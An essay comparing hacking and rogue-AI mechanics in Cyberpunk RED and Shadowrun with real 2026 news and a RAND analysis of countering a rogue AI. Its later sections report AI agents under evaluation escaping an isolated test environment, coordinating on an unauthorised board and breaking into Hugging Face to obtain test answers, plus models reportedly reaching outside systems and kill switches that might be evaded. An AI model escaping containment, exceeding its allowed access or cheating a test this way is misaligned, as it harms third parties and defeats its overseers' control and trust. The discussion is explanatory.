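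To get past a password, the player rolls a ten-sided die and adds the character's Interface, the netrunner's special skill. The total has to beat the password's difficulty. With Interface 6 against a difficulty of 8, the player needs to roll at least 3 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. According to *Netrunning*, a page in a fan-made handbook for RED, a failed attempt uses up only an action and the netrunner can keep trying. The chance of failing twice in a row against a difficulty of 8 is 4 percent. Against a difficulty of 12, the same netrunner needs at least 7 and will take two and a half attempts on average.

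A password delays the netrunner more than it keeps her out, and the delay matters because her friends may be under fire. In each round of combat, she can take either one physical action, such as shooting, or several actions in the network. She can walk around while doing either. Her goggles overlay the network on her view of the room, so she can see a guard coming.

R. Talsorian Games gives an example with a netrunner called Redeye, who gets three network actions a round. In the first round she cracks a password, looks ahead, sees a Hellhound (a piece of black ICE) on the next floor and starts a program that makes her faster. Then a guard knocks down her teammate Racer. Redeye has to choose between the job and her friend, and she gives up her network actions for the second round to shoot the guard. In the third, she goes down a floor and the Hellhound damages her brain before she can act,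 but she destroys it with two attacks and still has time to break the next password. All this takes less than ten seconds for the characters, and nobody at the table waits more than a few minutes.

Wieland first thought that a single path down through the floors made hacking too easy, but when he ran the game, he found that it gave the netrunner about the right amount of attention. He points out that a group can add complexity more easily than it can remove it.

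A gamemaster can build a small contained AI out of the same parts. RED has programs called Demons, which mainly operate turrets, drones and traps. A Demon is fairly weak in a fight inside the network, but the netrunner has to find it while it shoots at her body. An office building with a Demon in charge of its doors and guns is a version of the Renraku Arcology that a group can finish in one evening. The fighters keep the drones away from the netrunner while she goes down through the floors to switch the Demon off, so everyone has something to do inside the building.

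### How long GOD takes to find a decker

In Shadowrun's fifth edition, the decker's time limit comes from GOD, the Matrix police. A forum user explains the rules in *Ask the Shadowrun line developer stuff*, a question-and-answer thread on EN World. Any action that uses a cyberdeck's Attack rating (for breaking things) or Sleaze rating (for sneaking) is illegal. The first illegal action starts an Overwatch Score. The gamemaster then rolls two six-sided dice every fifteen minutes and adds the total to the score, even if the decker does nothing else. When the score reaches 40, GOD converges on the decker.

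Two dice average 7, so it takes about six rolls, or a little over 90 minutes, for time alone to reach 40. The exact moment is hard to predict:

| Time since the first illegal action | Chance that time alone has brought the score to 40 |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | none |
| 60 minutes | under 1 percent |
| 75 minutes | about 20 percent |
| 90 minutes | about 66 percent |
| 105 minutes | about 93 percent |

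A decker who does one small thing and waits has over an hour before GOD arrives, but most deckers have much less time because their targets also add to the score. In Shadowrun, players roll several six-sided dice and count each 5 or 6 as a hit. Every hit rolled in a device's defence adds one point to the decker's score, even if the decker wins. A system that defends with nine dice gets three hits on average, so about fourteen illegal actions against it would bring GOD down on the decker within minutes.

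Convergence does enough damage to the decker's cyberdeck that it may never work again, and it throws the decker out of the Matrix with a painful shock. GOD also reports the decker's physical location to the owners of the systems involved. This report is the best effect for the other players, because the whole group has to deal with armed guards who know where the decker is. The consequences are slightly milder inside a host, a large system with its own virtual space. There, a score of 40 lets the host see the intruder and start sending IC.

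Rebooting the deck resets the score to zero, but the decker loses all the access gained. At a score of 30 with one door left to open, the player has to decide whether to risk opening it or start again. This is a good decision to give a player, and the gamemaster doesn't need to invent a GOD agent or plan a patrol to create it.

### AIs on the players' side and the gamemaster's

Shadowrun's *Data Trails*, a fifth-edition sourcebook on the Matrix, has rules for AIs as player characters. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the fan-made campaign page, revises them. Depth measures an AI's power, and a new character starts with a Depth of 1 and half the attribute points a human gets. It can take nine boxes of damage to its core before an attack knocks it out. It also needs three hours a day to put its code back in order, the AI equivalent of sleep.

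These limits keep an AI from outshining its human teammates, but a character with no body could easily bring back the hacker problem. The campaign's rules give the AI reasons to travel with the group. It needs a home device, such as a drone or a commlink, for protection. It can't stay long in the decker's cyberdeck, because two users on one machine interfere with each other and the machine overheats after a few minutes. If the decker reboots to escape GOD, any AI on the deck reboots too.

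GOD also becomes more dangerous to an AI as the AI grows more powerful. Failing at an action that only AIs can take adds the AI's Depth to its Overwatch Score. The worst kind of failure adds three times as much, so an AI with a Depth of 5 could gain 15 points from one bad roll. A program called Horizon Clock lets an AI raise its own score in exchange for extra dice on its next action. An AI might do this to save a friend, knowing that GOD will find it sooner.

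A player who runs an AI soon sees GOD the way a fugitive does. The AI is also much less frightening, since everyone can read its character sheet and knows how many boxes of damage it has left. The campaign page softens the published rules, which shows how far sympathy for AIs can go. In its version, an attack that knocks out an AI no longer automatically destroys part of its code, and the AI recovers lost Depth. Under the published rules, an unlucky player's character could deteriorate over a few sessions.

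Shadowrun can still have frightening AIs because the campaign's rules leave the less human types to the gamemaster. Players who have had an AI on their team may find those types more disturbing, since they know how an AI behaves when it cares about people.

Cyberpunk RED's character roles are all human occupations, such as the netrunner, the fixer and the hired fighter called a solo. Players can use small AIs as equipment. R. Talsorian Games describes the programs in a cyberdeck as "AI-driven", and a netrunner can carry black ICE and send it after an enemy. But the gamemaster controls the powerful AIs of the Old Net and doesn't have to reveal what they want or how much damage they can take. This makes it easier to keep them frightening. It also means players will feel sorry for an AI only if the gamemaster gives it a good scene, as Cyberpunk 2077 does with Alt Cunningham. A group that never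 gets such a scene will probably treat every AI as a monster, which makes the question of who belongs behind the wall much less interesting.

### When the AI can't lose, or can't win

A gamemaster who gives an AI control of everything can easily leave the players with no useful choices. *Basic Game Structure, & Hacking as an Involved Deviation* (2017), an essay by a gamemaster who was playing Shadowrun at the time, sets out four tests for any part of a game with its own rules, such as combat or hacking. The part should be fun, dangerous, quick enough not to take over the session, and something players can make trivial by planning well.

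The last test is the most useful for a rogue AI. A gamemaster can make an AI far too strong to fight, as long as cutting the right cable disables it at once and the players have a fair chance to learn which cable that is. They might learn this from a retired engineer, an old maintenance plan or another AI with a grudge. If they do the research and the AI turns out to have a second power supply that nobody could have known about, they will reasonably stop planning. Aneki's kill codes in the arcology are the right sort of weakness, but a gamemaster should make sure that more than one person has them.

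Players can also easily beat a network's defences in ways the gamemaster never intended. In *From the Mayor's Desk* (2021), a column by RED designer James Hutt, a gamemaster writes that her players leave attack programs called Killers on the first floor of a network, lure its black ICE there and repeat this until nothing is left. She says only an enemy netrunner stops them, in which case they either send their friends to kill the netrunner in person or go home.

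Hutt answers that the corporations have the problem, since a new team is making them look foolish, and that they should hire netrunners to guard their networks. He also recommends longer and nastier architectures than the rulebook's random generator produces, with better loot to match. To involve the rest of the group, a corporation could buy up the characters' whole neighbourhood or send someone after one of their loved ones.

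The column also rules that Black ICE designed to attack programs will ignore a netrunner who isn't running any. A gamemaster can apply the same idea to an AI's guards, which might look only for drones or for people with weapons. Players can discover this by watching the guards, then use it to get in without having to beat the AI in a fight.

### A wall that nobody visits

The Blackwall has a different problem, which is that most characters have no reason to go near it. In PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077's lead quest designer explains why using cyberspace requires a bathtub*, the designer says V can break into guards' implants and local networks at any time and fairly safely, but needs special help from others to enter deep cyberspace. Pondsmith calls trips to the wider Net "insanely rare" and compares them to taking a jet to the Moon.

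In a video game that sends every player across the wall, the crossing is memorable because it is rare. At a table, a gamemaster who saves it for a special occasion could see the campaign end first. The simplest remedy comes from *Netwatch*, another page in the fan handbook, which suggests that NetWatch could hire the characters to investigate a threat from beyond the wall. The job pays well and demands absolute secrecy. The players then learn something about the wall early, and they have a secret that the Voodoo Boys or a journalist would pay for. They may do more with that secret than with a description of the wall.

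A group playing in RED's period needs to change this slightly, because NetWatch hasn't finished the Blackwall in 2045. The job could involve an entrance to the Old Net that NetWatch sealed or missed. This may suit a small group better, because the characters can guard, open or argue about a sealed door in a basement, but would find it hard to do anything with a wall around a whole network.

### A breach that doesn't end the campaign

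Once players know that the AIs could destroy civilisation, one failed roll at the Blackwall seems to leave the gamemaster with two bad options. Either the AIs break through and end the campaign, or little happens and the players stop taking the wall seriously.

In Cyberpunk RED, players can cause a serious AI disaster without destroying the rest of Night City, because networks are separate and something that gets into one architecture doesn't automatically reach the next. A single AI might take over a clinic or a block of flats, including its doors, lifts and machines. The players can contain it only if they act before someone carries it out on a chip or connects the building to the CitiNet.

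The gamemaster also has to decide when NetWatch arrives. *JGray Discord AMA 2026-06-01* (2026) includes a question to RED's line manager about how quickly it would respond if a netrunner tried to breach the Blackwall. For any agent who calls for backup, the fan handbook suggests rolling two six-sided dice to get the response time in minutes. The average is seven minutes, or about 140 three-second combat rounds, and the minimum is two minutes, or 40 rounds. A fight will almost certainly be over by then, so NetWatch works better as a reason to hurry than as reinforcements. The characters have a few minutes to shut the AI in, destroy the evidence or agree on a story.

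Shadowrun's convergence is a useful model for the consequences of failure. The decker loses an expensive machine and gets a splitting headache, and security teams learn the decker's address. These setbacks also give the group something to do next. A failed attempt at the Blackwall could work the same way. An AI might learn a character's name, keep a copy of a file from their cyberdeck or send a polite message to their mother. The gamemaster doesn't have to decide immediately what the AI wants.

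## How players, critics and journalists read these regimes

A wall across a whole network takes more explaining than a sealed door in a basement, and the blogger who timed the same break-in under several games' hacking rules isn't satisfied with the explanation in Cyberpunk RED. The authorities have shut down the old telecommunications grid, so the blogger asks why anyone needs firewalls against the AIs if no physical lines connect the two sides, and concludes, roughly, that readers aren't supposed to ask.

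### A wall where there are no wires

The complaint is right that a firewall does nothing between two networks that share no cable, radio link or hardware, because no traffic reaches it. The Blackwall makes sense only if the separation is incomplete. The published history gives some reason to think it is, since NetWatch sealed only the access points it could reach, and fan accounts describe the wall as running through the middle of old systems. People also keep making new links, because a netrunner who wants lost data has to connect something to the Old Net to get it.

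The real internet would also be hard to disconnect completely. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) concluded that even a huge effort to disconnect it physically would leave some routes open. It has too many redundant connections, many of them owned by companies. If Cyberpunk's authorities faced a similar problem, they could switch off the grid and still not know what remained connected.

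The servers behind the Blackwall need electricity and spare parts, and it is unclear who has supplied them in the more than fifty years between the DataKrash and 2077. Vermeer assumes that the AI in his scenario can survive without human maintainers because he wants to describe an extreme threat. The AIs behind the Blackwall seem to lack this ability, since Alt Cunningham says they are desperate for bodies. Perhaps they hire people who don't know whom they are working for, or run partly on systems whose human owners still pay for the electricity. A gamemaster could build a good adventure around a repair technician who unknowingly works for one of these AIs.

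The designers used a broken Net mainly to keep the netrunner with the other players, so they may not have worried much about its wiring.

### Whose network the wall protects

HeadTopics' *AI 해킹 도구 등장에 사이버펑크 2077 디스토피아 현실화 우려*, a Korean article about AI hacking tools, describes how limited intranets supplied by companies replaced the old internet in Cyberpunk 2077. The article treats this change, along with the return to passing memory chips by hand, as a sacrifice made for safety. The same facts also support a more political reading, in which the Blackwall protects corporate control at least as much as it protects people.

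Mike Pondsmith made a related argument about the real internet before the video game came out. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cyberpunk's creator on helping CD Projekt Red stay true*, the interviewer pointed out that he can replace a dead phone but doesn't control the networks and satellites that make it useful. Pondsmith replied that the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, is really about corporations that don't want people to have access to other people. He expected somebody to build an alternate net within six to eight years if neutrality failed.

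In Night City, the Blackwall blocks the obvious way to build a worldwide network free of corporations, which is to start with the old one, whose servers are still running. Anyone who tried would have to get past NetWatch and then past the AIs. The AIs also make the restriction easier to justify than a company slowing down its rivals' traffic, because few people will campaign to remove a barrier against programs that kill netrunners.

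The rogue AIs are dangerous, so even a city run by its own residents would need a barrier. The political reading is stronger as a criticism of who runs the wall than of the wall itself, because a more accountable operator could keep out the same AIs. In some accounts, community efforts produced the Data Pools that cities use instead of the old Net, a modest version of Pondsmith's alternate net.

Pondsmith may be happy to leave players arguing about this. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Mike Pondsmith*, he advises against preaching and describes his own method: "We just lay it out like a trap and they step on it." His example is the moment when a player looks at V's hands and realises that machines have replaced the arms from the elbow down. The drawback is that it is hard to tell a message he planted from one the players brought with them.

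Writing in Bullet Points Monthly, Yussef Cole compares himself to a netrunner who is trying to reach the sincere stories at the centre of the video game but keeps running into ICE, by which he means crass billboards, loot and filler. He stole car after car for a character called El Capitan before realising that the job would never lead anywhere. In the expansion, he is moved by Solomon Reed's regret, but Reed then drives off and leaves him to fill several days with errands. This kind of ICE protects nobody, except perhaps a studio that fears complaints about a short game. Cole thinks most big-budget games keep players away from their best work in this way.

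### Pity for Songbird, and a talking gun

It is easy to argue that the AIs behind the Blackwall are prisoners. Some are copies of people whom Arasaka attacked with Soulkiller, and they have done nothing to deserve exile. The military AIs didn't choose to be weapons. The word "prisoner" fits the copied humans best, because they once had homes and families on the other side. It fits the other AIs less well, because they hold most of the old network and the wall also keeps people out of it.

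Players' sympathy doesn't necessarily extend to the AIs themselves. In these examples, players are reacting to Songbird, the woman connected to the AIs. In MeinMMO's *Für eine mächtige Waffe verkaufte ich meine Seele in Cyberpunk 2077*, the editor Caro explains that she had previously refused to hand Songbird over because their situations were so alike that it felt like betraying V. She later did it for a weapon and kept that outcome. Commenters on PlayGround.ru's *Руководитель Cyberpunk 2 рассказал, что у Phantom Liberty изначально был* disagree about Songbird. One would hand her over for free once her deception came out, while another considers her essentially the same as V, who also wants to survive at any cost.

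The Erebus won Caro over. She describes it as a gun containing an AI from beyond the Blackwall, with an eye that moves and blinks. When the gun brings an enemy below a third of their health, the AI attacks their nervous system and they scream as if possessed. The gun then remarks, sounding almost bored, on how fragile humanity is.

An AI shut inside a gun, which kills when somebody else pulls the trigger, is about as close to a prisoner as any AI in the game. Caro describes her reaction to the gun as love at first sight, but she loves it as a weapon and compares V to a warlock who has made a pact. The AI's contempt for people makes it easier to enjoy the gun this way. The gun would have been much less fun to use if the writers had made the AI beg to be let out.

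The Erebus also complicates the praise for the mission in which V finds its plans. CHIP's *W tamtej chwili Redzi celowo złamali zasady Cyberpunka 2077* (2026) argues that players remember how powerless people are against the AIs better because the studio let them experience it instead of just telling them. It also warns that someone who has spent dozens of hours making V stronger may feel cheated when that strength stops mattering. Caro's reaction suggests a different problem, which is that some players probably remember the gun better than the fear. She went through the same helplessness and came out with a favourite weapon, made partly from the robot that had hunted her.

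Cole doesn't discuss the bunker, but it lacks much of the clutter he complains about. It is one of only two sequences in the expansion that CHIP's critic remembers perfectly, which is good evidence for Cole's view that the filler gets in the way.

### Deus in a housing block and a bot on a leash

Some fans use these stories in their own games. Teksura's *Deus Machina* outlines a plot that a Shadowrun community played through in four adventures, set between December 2080 and February 2082. A technomancer known as the White Eye lives in the ACHE, the housing complex that replaced the Renraku Arcology, and leads a gang called the 404s. The White Eye is collecting fragments of Deus and high-quality server components to put the AI back together.

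This is a sensible continuation of the published history, which never establishes that Deus died. It also exposes a weakness in one of the better ways to prevent Deus's return, watching the few computers powerful enough to hold it. A watcher would probably miss one that a gang was assembling from parts in a block of flats. The 404s would also be hard to investigate, because most of them joined to get rich and don't know what their leader wants. Questioning them would reveal only ordinary Matrix crime. Deus's carriers in 2061 were useful to it for a similar reason.

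Cyberpunk fans encountered a real AI on ChoomBattler, a fan-made website where people play a simulation of the official Cyberpunk card game. According to PlayGround.ru, the site's developers became suspicious of an account that had reached the top of the rankings with 92 wins and 5 losses, most of them within a single day and with no break for sleep. They contacted the owner, who had trained a neural network as a personal experiment. It had learned the game from scratch by playing millions of matches against copies of itself.

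Instead of banning the bot, the developers took it off the rankings and gave it its own place at the top of the site as "The Rogue AI". Anyone can challenge it to an unranked match, and those who win get a badge. The bot sees only what a human opponent would see, so it can't look at the other player's hand or deck. It still wins about 97 percent of the time, with more than 15,500 victories and 468 defeats. At that rate, an average challenger would need about 24 games for an even chance of winning once.

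The name is a joke, since the bot has an owner and nobody claims that it is self-aware. But the developers had a small containment problem, and they solved it well. They noticed the bot because it was active around the clock, much as a hunter in the old Net might notice a relay station that was too busy. Then they kept it out of the competition between humans, which was the one thing it was spoiling. They could leave everything else open to it because the worst it could do was beat people at cards.

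### The Blackwall in the news

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had carried out the attack. The following week, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

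Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Their report is a useful check on a company's account of its own accident, although they did the work on OpenAI's premises.

A user of the Privacy Guides forum responded that Cyberpunk's Blackwall had been breached, and also mentioned Skynet, Jurassic Park and the comic-book android Amazo. On the same forum, mountainofmeat (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have hacked Hugging Face by accident because its model was so focused on solving the test. mountainofmeat also admitted underestimating how much damage a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its makers', could do.

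The plainer description is more accurate. The agents came from a company's own tests, whereas the AIs behind the Blackwall live in a network that people abandoned decades ago. OpenAI's barrier was meant to keep the agents in, and it failed while they were doing a task OpenAI had given them. Jurassic Park is a better comparison than the Blackwall because there, too, the owner of the enclosure had made what was inside it. Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped the intruders, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part.

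Shadowrun offers closer parallels. Like OpenAI, Renraku lost control of its own product in its own facility, though it told outsiders much less about it. Deus had a grievance, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its agents did. Mirage is more like those agents, because it was only trying to complete an assignment.

Whether the agents were "rogue" depends on the definition. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that about 17,600 recovered actions do not make a rogue AI. He wants readers to separate what the models did from what the systems around them permitted, and both from what Hugging Face confirmed. In the games, a rogue AI is self-aware, and nobody has shown that these agents were. Vermeer defines a rogue AI much more broadly, as one that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The agents plausibly met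 that definition during the few days of the attack, even though OpenAI had told them to hack something.

Two news articles from 2026 make a more general comparison with the game. A columnist for the Polish site naTemat thinks real events have begun to resemble dystopian fiction, and hopes that the planned sequel, Cyberpunk 2, will finally explore the Blackwall. The columnist complains that AI stayed in the background of the first game until the credits. The column also cites the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks what AI users report on the social network X. It recorded more than 300 cases in July, nearly twice as many as in June. However, this is a count of reports, and some of the increase may have come from people paying more attention because AI break-ins were in the news that month.

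The Korean article carried by HeadTopics cites an admission by the AI company Anthropic that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached outside systems. The article argues that the game's picture of the future was pure fantasy in 2020 but may not be now. The main danger it describes is that people will have to rely on one AI to protect them from another, as they do with the Blackwall. It also acknowledges that humans still control today's AI hacking tools, a large difference from a world where AIs have taken over the internet.

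Before the events of 2026, Pondsmith told Rock Paper Shotgun in a discussion of terrorism that Cyberpunk is "a parallel future rather than a prediction of our future". He also admitted that a writer who follows current trends will sometimes write something painfully familiar. A resemblance between the game and the news is therefore unsurprising, but it is weak evidence about what will happen next, because the writers chose the Blackwall's history to make a good setting.

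### The same remedies in a real analysis

Vermeer examines several measures that both games also use. He imagines an AI that has spread across the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, then considers three things the United States might do quickly and alone. It could detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, shut down the internet, or release other programs to fight the AI. He cites no games, so nothing suggests that he took the ideas from them.

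Shadowrun's Second Crash combined something like all three and did terrible harm to the public. Vermeer similarly worries that an electromagnetic pulse might harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI, which could have shielded machines or backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

An internet shutdown could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and other services people need in an emergency. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Somebody would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet. NetWatch never managed to clear the rogue AIs from the Old Net.

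Vermeer considers programs that fight the AI somewhat more promising, but highly speculative. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. These vermin sound uncomfortably like the R.A.B.I.D.S., which spread far beyond their maker's control. Ideally, they would contain a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to destroy them, so Vermeer suggests their makers might leave it out.

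Kill switches may not work even when a company builds them for its own AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are working on them, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

The other kind of program would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. To win, it might need as much independence as its target, and then its makers might not be able to control it either. If they restricted it, it might be too weak to win. The Blackwall has much the same problem, since NetWatch has to trust an AI to stop other AIs. Vermeer suggests that the hunter might overcome its restrictions because it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could. That advantage would help less in Cyberpunk, where the AIs have had the Old Net's servers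 for decades.

The paper doesn't settle whether a Blackwall would work, because Vermeer leaves out the closest real measure, network segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts). He also leaves out attempts to deter or persuade an AI, so the paper doesn't assess the Voodoo Boys' plan either. He thinks such options are probably essential to an overall strategy, but he wanted to study measures that could work globally and at short notice. He concludes that those measures are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

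RAND has also used role-playing to study the problem. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was a reliable way to identify who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Hugging Face spent several days in July 2026 without knowing whose model had attacked it, and the soldiers outside the Renraku Arcology went without an answer for much longer.
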